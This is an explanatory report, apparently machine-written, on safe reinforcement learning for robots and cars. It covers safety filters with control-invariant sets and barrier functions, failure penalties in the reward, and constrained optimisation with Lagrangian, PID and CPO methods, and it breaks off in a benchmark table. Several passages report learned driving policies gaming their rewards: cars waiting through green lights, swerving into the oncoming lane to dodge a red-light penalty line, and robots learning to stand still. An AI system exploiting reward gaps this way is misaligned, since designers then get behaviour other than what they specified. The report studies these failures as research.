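# Certified learning: safe reinforcement learning with a learned controller and a safety filter

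## The control problem and the ways to make a learned controller safe

Certified learning is a design for safe reinforcement learning on physical machines such as robots, drones and cars. A learned controller, usually a neural network, performs the task, and a certificate corrects its unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. The certificate is a mathematical object that marks which actions keep the machine safe. Machine learning produces controllers that improve with experience but come with few guarantees. The design therefore also draws on control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems by feedback, which supplies proofs that a system will never reach certain states.

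### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning produces a controller without anyone writing its rules by hand. At each step, the system is in some state, a list of numbers that describes it well enough to predict what comes next. The controller picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and a formula chosen by the designer gives the step a numerical score, called the reward. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

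*Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives a small example. A point robot must cross a square room to reach a goal, going around a block that extends halfway across the floor. The state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The action is the acceleration along each axis, between −1 and 1. Each step earns a reward of −0.01 times the distance to the goal state, arrival earns 10, and a collision earns −5.

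The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the expected sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

J = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The E stands for an average over any randomness in the system and the policy.

Many algorithms train two networks at once, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a state, V(x), which is the return the current policy will collect from there. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes how the critic's feedback improves the actor. After each action, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(next state) − V(state), which compares what happened with what the critic had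 predicted. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it again. If the error is negative, the algorithm makes that choice less likely. The critic is needed only to train the actor, so the finished machine can run without it.

This procedure doesn't require a model of how the system moves, so it works on many systems, but it can be dangerous. An untrained actor picks its actions more or less at random and learns to avoid collisions by having them. Wang plotted every path the robot took during training without a filter, and several run into the block. A crash in simulation does no damage, but a crash on a real drone can destroy it. Even a fully trained policy may do something odd in a state it never reached in training. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the guarantees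 that come with each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without equations for the system.

### What a model of the system is

To rule out a crash, a designer has to know something about how the system responds to actions. The usual way to write this down is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, u is the action and x' is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) is what the system does when the action is zero, and g(x) gives the direction and strength with which the action pushes it. Systems of this form are control-affine: for a given state, doubling the action doubles its push. The form leaves f and g free to be as nonlinear as they like.

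For example, a car driving straight at a wall, at distance d and speed v, follows d' = −v and v' = u, where the action u ranges from −8 metres per second squared (full brakes) to +3 (full throttle). Here f is (−v, 0) and g is (0, 1). Wang tests his method on a pendulum, which is only a little harder. Its angular acceleration is 14.7 sin θ − 0.3 θ' + 3u, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the motor torque. The gravity and friction terms are part of f, and the motor's coefficient of 3 is part of g.

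A model is a set of such equations that someone has reason to believe describe the system. Some models come from physics, some from measurements, and many from both. Schoellig and colleagues write the general case as a nominal part, for what the designer already knows, plus a part fitted to data. The nominal part is zero when the designer has no prior knowledge of the system.

No model matches the machine exactly, so control engineers add a disturbance w to account for the mismatch. The next state then depends on the current state, the action and w. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) include wind, motor wear and modelling error in w. They also point out that any recorded history fits some model of this kind. In the extreme case, the next state equals w, and no observation could refute the model, but it could not support a useful guarantee. A proof of safety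 therefore always depends on a bound on the model's error. A tighter bound supports a stronger conclusion but is more likely to be false.

### Why avoiding failure one step at a time is not enough

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Examples from Hsu and colleagues include a car leaving the highway, a robotic prosthesis forcing a joint past its range, and a drone falling out of the sky. This requirement covers all future time because a machine usually runs for longer than it can plan ahead.

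Predicting one step ahead and forbidding any action that leads straight into the failure set is not enough to keep a system safe, because failure may become unavoidable many steps before it happens. In the car example, the failure set is every state with d below zero. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from the wall, and its controller acts ten times a second. One more step at full throttle brings it to about 13 metres, which is not a failure, so the check allows it. The check continues to allow full throttle for several more steps, until the wall is less than one step away. But at full braking the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at 15 metres it is already too close. Even if it brakes as hard as possible from there, it hits the wall at about 45 kilometres an hour.

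So the designer must exclude the doomed states as well as the failed ones. For the car, the stopping distance marks the border. Define a margin

m = d − v²/16

and consider all the states in which m is at least zero. The margin changes at the rate m' = −v(1 + u/8). Under full braking, u = −8 and this rate is exactly zero, so the margin holds steady until the car stands still, and a car that stands still can stay there. From every state in the set, then, some choice of actions keeps the car in the set for ever.

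That property is called control invariance. A set of states is control-invariant if some policy keeps the next state in the set whenever the current state is in it. If the set also contains no failure states, a system that starts inside it can stay safe indefinitely. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish control invariance from forward invariance, which concerns one fixed policy. The car's set is forward invariant under the policy "always brake" but not under "always accelerate". It is still control-invariant, because control invariance requires only that one policy keep the car in the set.

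The states outside the failure set usually do not form such a set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction for control engineers, notes that generally no admissible controller can keep the system inside the allowed region from every state in it. At best, a controller can keep the system inside the region's largest control-invariant subset, called the viability kernel or the maximal safe set. For the car, this subset is exactly the states with m ≥ 0, since a moving car with m < 0 hits the wall whatever the driver does.

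It is easy to find a control-invariant set but hard to find a large one. The set of all parked positions qualifies, but Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that stays in it might not satisfy customers. Prototype self-driving cars have shown a milder form of this problem on real roads, leaving the highway at an off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute the maximal set, so designers use a smaller one, which prevents the robot from making some moves that would have been safe.

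Errors in the model also carry over to the set. If rain cuts the car's braking from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second grows from 25 metres to 40. A car that relies on the dry-road margin will then crash from some states that the calculation marked as safe. A robust version of the definition requires an action that works under every disturbance within a stated bound, so the car must always leave enough distance to stop on a wet road, even when the road is dry.

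### A policy and a filter

Certified learning uses a control-invariant set to check the policy's actions at every step:

state → policy → proposed action → safety filter → executed action → system → new state

In each state, the safe action set consists of the actions that keep the system inside the control-invariant set. If the policy proposes one of these, the safety filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter either substitutes the nearest safe action (called projection) or hands control to a fallback policy designed only to keep the system safe. The filter uses the certificate to check whether an action is safe. For the car, the certificate is the margin m. At 20 metres per second, the filter allows full throttle at a distance of 60 metres but replaces it with full braking at 25 metres. In Wang's thesis, the certificate is a neural network trained to act as a control barrier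 function, which limits how fast the system may approach the border of the set. Other versions compute the set in advance by working backwards from the failure states, or plan a new safe escape route at every step.

The argument for safety is an induction. The system starts inside the set, every executed action keeps it inside, and every state inside has at least one safe action. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, and the filter can protect the machine while the policy is still learning. Hsu and colleagues see this as a division of labour in which one team can build the filter without knowing the task and another can train the policy without thinking about safety. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the filter as part of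 the environment, so the learning algorithm trains on a car that cannot hit walls.

### Two uses of the name

This report has so far used "certified learning" in the sense of Wang's thesis, which sorts safe reinforcement learning into three groups. The first, safety encouragement, includes risk in the learning objective or steers policy updates in safer directions. The second treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost under a budget. The third, certified learning, uses a neural controller for performance and a separate certificate for safety.

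Wang classifies the first two as safe reinforcement learning without guarantees, which slightly understates what the second can do. According to the thesis's appendix, a CMDP can include hard constraints, which must hold at every step, and linear programming can solve a CMDP with finitely many states and a known model. Wang's practical objection is that an exact solution remains an open question for continuous, high-dimensional systems, which include nearly all robots.

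A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses the same term more broadly. Its page, MIT AeroAstro's *Certified Learning for Control*, covers any method that learns a certificate for a learned controller, and lists three kinds of certificate. Barrier functions prove that a system stays inside a set. Lyapunov functions, which behave like an energy that runs down over time, prove that it settles at a target. Contraction metrics prove that a controller can bring it back to a planned path. Only barrier functions are directly about safety, since a system can hit a wall and still settle at its target.

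*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), the group's survey, describes methods that search for a policy and its certificate at the same time. The certificate may then certify the policy itself as safe, without a filter. This arrangement does not fit any of Wang's three groups. The two senses overlap, however, because the survey also explains how a certificate can filter the actions of a separate policy.

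### The rival designs and where they part

There are therefore four competing designs. The simplest penalizes danger in the reward, on the assumption that a policy will learn to avoid whatever is penalized heavily enough. In the CMDP approach, the designer instead sets a limit on expected cost, and the algorithm works out how heavily to weigh safety against reward. A third design certifies the finished policy and then runs it without a filter. Certified learning, in Wang's sense, keeps the filter in place, on the view that a guarantee should not depend on what the policy has learned.

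These designs differ most clearly in what they guarantee. A CMDP limits an average, and Oh and colleagues object that a policy can respect the average and still fail catastrophically on a rare run. A filter with a valid certificate rules out such runs. When the certificate is a neural network, its validity is a serious question, because training checks the network at a finite number of states and the machine will visit others. Many researchers also hold that filtering disturbs learning and lowers the reward that a policy can reach, whereas Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower it in the long run. All these arguments assume a model, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee holds on a machine with worn brakes, noisy sensors and a controller that can act only a limited number of times a second.

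## Putting the danger into the reward

The simplest alternative to a safety filter is to penalize failure in the reward. The designer doesn't have to write down the equations of motion, work out a control-invariant set or install a second component on the machine. The learning algorithm doesn't change either, because the penalty is just another term in the sum it already maximizes. After a few simulated cars have hit the wall, the critic assigns a low value to the states just before impact, then to the states that lead there, and the actor begins to brake earlier. A well-trained policy can learn to keep its stopping distance without being given the formula for it.

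A safety filter takes much more preparation than a penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a valid control barrier function is very hard to design, and that the designer must still find a good controller, which is often just as hard. A penalty combines both tasks in one optimisation. The paper also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed algorithms built specifically to respect constraints.

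### Subtracting a cost or ending the episode

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount p that the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the system enters the failure set. Designers who run a filter sometimes penalise its interventions in the same way. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives typical values for a car-like robot that must get out of a tight corner: 500 points for reaching the exit, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. The robot also earns a small reward for heading towards the exit and another for moving, to discourage it from freezing on the spot. The penalties are large because a collision can leave the car unable to recover and, on a real robot, can break the sensors.

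Alternatively, the designer can end the episode at the first failure, so that the policy loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated cars this way. The reward is the percentage of the route completed, so a car that crashes halfway loses 50 of the 100 possible points. The explicit penalty for a crash is only 1 point, because the car crashes on most trips early in training, and a large penalty would punish it for setting off at all. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses a softer version, in which each violation removes the future reward only with some probability. The paper tests this on Solo, a real four-legged robot, as it crosses obstacles.

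Ending an episode at a collision punishes a robot only if the remaining steps would have earned it a positive total reward. If it loses a point at every step, a robot that cannot find its goal scores best by crashing at once. Termination also cuts short the practice that an untrained robot needs. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) describes termination at the first collision as standard in robot navigation and proposes allowing several collisions per episode instead. In simulation, this let robots reach a given success rate with less experience. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which a robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without an extra reward term for keeping its distance reached a 100% collision rate. In the main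 experiments, the arm could pass through the simulated pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 points per step.

### Why shaping with a potential cannot add safety

Some rewards exist only to speed up learning, such as a few points for each metre of progress towards the goal. Adding them can go wrong. A robot that earns points for approaching the goal and loses none for retreating can go back and forth for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions are harmless. The designer picks a potential Φ, any function that gives each state a number, and adds to each step the term

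γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Over an episode of T steps, with each term discounted in the usual way, the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs and only the two ends remain:

total added = γᵀ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the episode never ends, the first part shrinks to zero. If it does end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which has the same effect. The total is then −Φ(first state), whatever the policy does. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the change doesn't affect which policy is best.

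A potential therefore cannot by itself make the optimal policy safer. Suppose a designer gives every state near a wall a potential of −10. Ignoring the discount, a robot loses 10 points when it comes close and regains them when it moves away. It also regains them if it hits the wall, because the episode then ends in a state with potential zero. The designer could give the crash itself a potential of −100, but then −100γᵀ stays in the total and acts as an ordinary penalty.

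Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further knowledge of the system, any other kind of addition (apart from rescaling the whole reward) may change which policy is best. A designer who wants a safer optimum therefore has to give up the invariance. The robot arm's distance term gives it up because, despite the name "potential field", the reward subtracts a multiple of the field itself at every step instead of the difference between two steps. The arm therefore loses reward for as long as it stays near a pillar. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, most successful robot learning has used direct shaping terms that lack the invariance.

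### When a finite penalty is enough

Engineers have usually chosen the penalty p by trial and error. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is a finite threshold p\* such that for every larger penalty, all optimal policies are safe from every state in the maximal safe set. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can, so in theory, raising p further above the threshold does not reduce their reward.

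The proof compares states on the two sides of the border. From a doomed state, failure arrives after at most T steps, so the penalty counts for at least γᵀp at the moment the state becomes doomed. The system can collect only a limited reward in the meantime. Raising p therefore pushes the value of every doomed state down without limit. It leaves the value of a safe policy alone, since a safe policy never pays. At some finite p, every doomed state is worth less than every safe one, and no optimal policy crosses the border. In discrete time the threshold is

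p\* = [ R (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

R is the highest reward per step in any doomed state, and V_min is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the safe set or is taken outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the system inside.

In the car example, suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 per step and there are ten steps a second. At 20 metres per second or less, a car that can no longer stop in time hits the wall within 2.5 seconds, so T is 25. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a threshold of about 31. With γ = 0.9, later rewards count for less and the threshold rises to about 146. If failure could take 100 steps to arrive, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would exceed 400,000.

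The penalty threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simple satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at its target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned a point for being near the right height at any speed, including speeds from which it could no longer recover, the threshold was 111. A reward that subtracted points for high speed and thruster use raised the threshold to 136, because failure ended the losses that a safe satellite would have kept incurring.

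The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The system is deterministic and starts inside the maximal safe set.
- Rewards have a finite upper and lower limit.
- One time limit T applies to every doomed state. In continuous time this rules out Lipschitz dynamics, the well-behaved equations that control engineers normally use, because such models often allow failure to take arbitrarily long.

Designers can rarely compute p\* because the formula requires knowledge of the safe set, which they used penalties to avoid needing. A larger problem is that the theorem describes optimal policies, while a real training run stops at some other policy. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the value function, because correcting the value of one state then changes the values of others. They leave that case open. The theorem also does not limit the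 crashes an untrained policy has while it learns.

Many popular algorithms also depart from the theorem by rewarding randomness. They add a bonus, scaled by a setting called the temperature, for policies that spread their choices over many actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then makes the policy perfectly safe, because every action keeps some probability. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the policy's most likely action is safe in every state of the maximal safe set, and engineers often deploy only that action. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so the bonus also encourages the policy to stay further back. In simulated pendulum and hopping-robot tests, policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger disturbances, but at high temperatures some of the hopping robots learned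 to stand still.

### Two routes and one penalty

Randomness in the system itself causes more trouble. Suppose a robot can take route A, which returns 10 points on average before penalties and fails in 2% of episodes, or route B, which returns 8 and never fails. With a penalty p for failure, A returns 10 − 0.02p on average, so the optimal policy takes B only if p is greater than 100. If A fails in 0.1% of episodes instead, the threshold is 2,000. With a penalty of 500, the robot would then take the risky route, since A would still return 9.5 on average.

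In general, the penalty must exceed 2/q to deter the agent from taking route A, where q is the probability of failure. In a deterministic system, A would fail either always or never, so any penalty above 2 would be enough. With chance involved, the required penalty grows without limit as failure gets rarer. A penalty therefore makes the agent weigh the risk of a crash against the reward. If a crash is really as bad as losing 500 points, taking route A at odds of one in a thousand is sensible. But if the designer meant that the agent should never crash, the penalty doesn't express that requirement.

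Setting p very high also causes problems. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trips along route A contain no failure, and the size of the penalty doesn't affect the learner until one happens. Wang likewise says that methods of this kind work poorly when dangerous situations are a small part of the training data. Once failures do appear, the large penalties make the scores vary widely. With p at 3,000, the average score is 7 for A and 8 for B, but the score of a single trip along A has a standard deviation of about 95. The learner needs roughly 9,000 trips along A to bring the standard error of A's average down to 1, the difference between the two routes.

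Too large a penalty can also stop the robot from doing its job. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested this on a simulated robot that had to press a button. When the collision penalty was very high, a standard method for learning several solutions at once produced policies that never touched the button, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

Penalties also work poorly for holding risk at a chosen level above zero. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which a risky action earns a reward and then leads to failure, and the designer will accept failure 10% of the time. The optimal policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of these two policies scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer the learner toward the 10% the designer wanted. Methods that use Lagrange multipliers to adjust the penalty during training start from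 this problem.

### Measured failure rates

The best measurements come from driving simulators, where crashes hurt no one and cars can cover very long distances. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple reward: 1 point for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Episodes did not end early. The cars crashed constantly at first. After training, in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, an average of 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. Each scene lasts only nine seconds, so this collision rate amounts to about one collision per half hour of driving.

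With their termination method, Jaeger and colleagues' driver, CaRL, had about a seventh as many collisions with other vehicles as Roach, an earlier learned driver with a more complicated reward. CaRL also trained on 30 times as much data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Roach's reward favored standing still at a red light, and some of the cars learned to wait through the green for the next red. CaRL's reward removed this behavior. In a second simulator, built from recorded traffic, CaRL's collision score was 97.4 out of 100, compared with 98.8 for a replay of the human drivers. Nobody has yet shown that the policy works in a real car.

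*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and Hertzberg, reports the most impressive figure. After 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated practice, the policy trained by its system, Gigaflow, averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or more than 3 million kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues put American drivers at one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres. The comparison favours the policy, because it was tested in the simulator where it had trained, among cars running the same policy. Still, the result is good evidence that penalties can make failure very rare when crashes do no harm and practice is nearly unlimited.

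Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. The penalty for a collision at 20 metres per second was up to 3 points, equal to the reward for 12 waypoints, and the heavier collision penalties also came with termination. Their better model had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow on one set of benchmarks but did worse on another, and they judge the collision and off-road rates "too high for real-world use".

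In their training data, each simulated car had its own penalty for leaving the road, drawn at random between 0 and 1 before the adjustment for speed. Cars with very low penalties left the road more often, but above 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. The remaining failures probably had more to do with the limits of the policy, and with information it wasn't given, such as each car's tyre grip, than with the size of the penalty.

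The policy also exploited a gap in the penalty for running red lights. The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. They suggest adding another penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

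## Limiting expected cost by constrained optimisation

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) replaces the hand-picked penalty with a budget for danger. The standard account of the theory is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Each step now produces two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its expected discounted total is

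J_C = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ]

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return J among those with J_C ≤ d, where d is the budget.

In the two-route example, suppose the designer sets a budget of 0.01 failures per episode. Always taking route A (10 points, 2% failures) would exceed it. The best policy takes route A half the time and route B (8 points, no failures) the other half, which gives a failure rate of 1% and an average return of 9 points. The Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, written λ, is 100, the penalty per failure at which the two routes score equally. It is also the rate at which the return rises as the budget is loosened. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.011 lets the robot take route A 55% of the time and adds 0.1 points, or 100 points per unit of budget. A penalty of 100 alone would not determine the policy, because every mix of the two routes would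 score the same, so the budget is needed to select the even split.

### What a budget makes easier

The main advantage is that the designer states the task and the safety requirement separately, each in its own units. An engineer can discuss "at most one collision per hundred trips" with a customer, but not "a collision is worth −100". The limit also doesn't have to change when the reward does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times larger. A designer using a fixed penalty would therefore have to retune it.

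Tuning a penalty by hand can be difficult. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The robot left the region and incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the coefficient was 5.

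Like a penalty, a CMDP needs no equations of motion, because the algorithm estimates costs from experience just as it estimates rewards. A CMDP also suits costs that should be limited on average, such as wear on a robot's parts (an example from Stooke and colleagues), energy use and passenger discomfort. For instance, it doesn't matter if a delivery robot drains its battery a little faster on one trip and a little slower on the next. A filter that forbade every high-cost action would be unsuitable for these costs.

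### Learning the multiplier

The most common algorithms combine the return and the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J − λ(J_C − d)

The policy tries to make L large, while λ moves in the direction that makes L small. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Update two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
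3. Adjust the policy towards actions with a high reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. An action's advantage is how much more it leads to, in total, than the policy's usual behaviour from the same state.
4. Replace λ by λ + α(J_C − d), or by zero if the result is negative. The learning rate α sets how fast λ moves.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a code library, gives an example in which the cost limit is 25, the latest episode cost is 50, λ starts at 0.001 and α is 0.035. The formula in step 4 raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. The library also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not cause a huge change in the policy. After this update, reward has about 53% of the weight in the next adjustment and cost 47%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation, which rises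 while the policy is over the limit and can fall once it is safely under.

### Why the cost oscillates

A multiplier that adjusts slowly tends to overshoot. Suppose the robot with two routes starts by always taking A, with λ at zero. Its failure rate is twice the 1% budget, so λ rises, but A remains the better route until λ passes 100. Even then the robot's policy changes gradually, and λ keeps rising as long as the failure rate is above 1%. By the time the robot takes each route half the time, λ is far above 100 and pushes the policy further towards B. The failure rate drops below 1%, λ starts to fall, and the cycle repeats.

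With x for the probability of taking route A and η for the policy's learning rate, small gradient steps approximately follow

x' = 0.02 η (100 − λ)

λ' = 0.02 α (x − 0.5)

These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. The probability x oscillates around one half and λ around 100, a quarter of a cycle apart, and neither settles. Real tasks usually have some damping, but Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the simulated tasks they tried, with the same quarter-cycle lag. Convergence proofs for these methods require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the algorithm may run many policies that exceed the cost limit before λ rises enough to correct them.

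Step 4 adds up past errors, which makes it an integral controller, and integral control on its own is prone to oscillation. Stooke and colleagues therefore added two terms to λ. One is proportional to the current excess over the budget and acts as friction in the pendulum equations. The other responds to a rising cost, so λ can increase before the policy reaches the limit. The result is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a type widely used in industry. It removed most of the oscillation in their tests and kept returns high. Raising α also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot learned less.

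Jumping straight to the best λ for the current policy doesn't help. L is linear in λ, so its minimum lies at zero when the policy is under budget and at the largest permitted value when it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this exact response "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the lag. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate and cancel the drift in cost that learning causes, and gradually tighten the budget, starting from the policy's initial cost. They report up to 74% fewer violations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget and is stronger when the cost responds less to changes in the policy. PID control can be fragile when there are several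 constraints. In a test in *LOCU* (2026), it held the costs fairly steady at their limits only within a narrow range of settings.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam et al., tries to keep every intermediate policy within budget. At each update, it solves a small optimisation problem instead of carrying λ over from the previous update. It looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, among those that have an estimated cost of at most d and lie within a trust region around the old policy. A policy is in the trust region if its average KL divergence from the old policy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most a small number δ.

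The trust region matters because CPO estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. If the two policies behave alike, they visit similar states and the estimate is good. If they differ, the new policy may wander into states that the data doesn't cover. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error. After an exact update,

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

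Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one.

The bound was the first of its kind for neural network policies, but it is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the square root is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible outcome once ε is above about 0.07. To reduce the excess to ε, the designer would have to shrink δ by a factor of about two million, and the policy would then barely change at each update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis to a stricter constraint, notes the same dependence on γ and adds that the bounds leave out the error from estimating costs and advantages from a finite number of runs.

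The working algorithm also departs from the theorem. For a large network, it replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations, then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If an update still exceeds the cost limit and no permitted step can fix it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, which they built by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

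In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit through most of training, while the cost under a basic Lagrangian method spiked when the four-legged robot learned to run. Starting the Lagrangian method's multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

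### Stricter limits

Average cost can hide large differences between episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a standard Lagrangian method on a simulated car that had to reach a target. About 79% of episodes stayed within the cost limit, but 13% had costs more than four times the limit. The mean cost, 36.1, was not typical of either group. Several variants of the CMDP constrain more than the mean cost.

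A per-step constraint limits the expected cost at each time step, so a policy can't offset a dangerous manoeuvre with low costs during the rest of the episode. Risk still accumulates across steps, and a limit of one in 100,000 on the failure probability per step allows a failure probability of about 1% over an episode of 1,000 steps.

A state-wise constraint applies the limit from each state separately, so safe behaviour from easy starting states can't offset unsafe behaviour from hard ones. The algorithm then needs a multiplier λ for every state, and in practice a neural network outputs it. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse. One reason is that the network generalises, so raising λ at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby.

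A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level. It would rule out a policy like the car's if the designer allowed only 5% of episodes to exceed that level, but it doesn't limit how bad those episodes are. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with a trust region like CPO's.

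These constraints are mostly equivalent when the only concern is a single catastrophic failure. If an episode has a cost of 1 when the robot crashes and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, so a chance constraint on crashing is the same as a budget on expected cost. A CVaR constraint is equivalent to a smaller budget. In the two-route example, limiting the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes to 0.01 allows failures in only 0.1% of all episodes. The robot may then take route A 5% of the time, for a return of 8.1. Each of these limits permits some crashes unless it is zero.

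A designer could set the budget d to zero, and Oh and colleagues describe their requirement of no failures as this limiting case. But when d is zero, J_C − d can't be negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and the Lagrangian method becomes a penalty that grows after every failure. The usual theory also stops applying. For example, the analysis by Belouadah and colleagues assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

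### Results on current benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers eight simulated tasks, such as steering around hazards or walking under a low ceiling, at three difficulty levels. It trained each method for 500 million steps, repeated most runs with ten random seeds, and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a "safe" policy can be in a hazard for 24 steps of every episode. All but one of the methods in the table build on or resemble PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each policy update small, and the first row is PPO itself.

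| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe at the end of training | Highest safe return (of 24 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with PID control | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a cost limit | 83% | 6 |
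| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |

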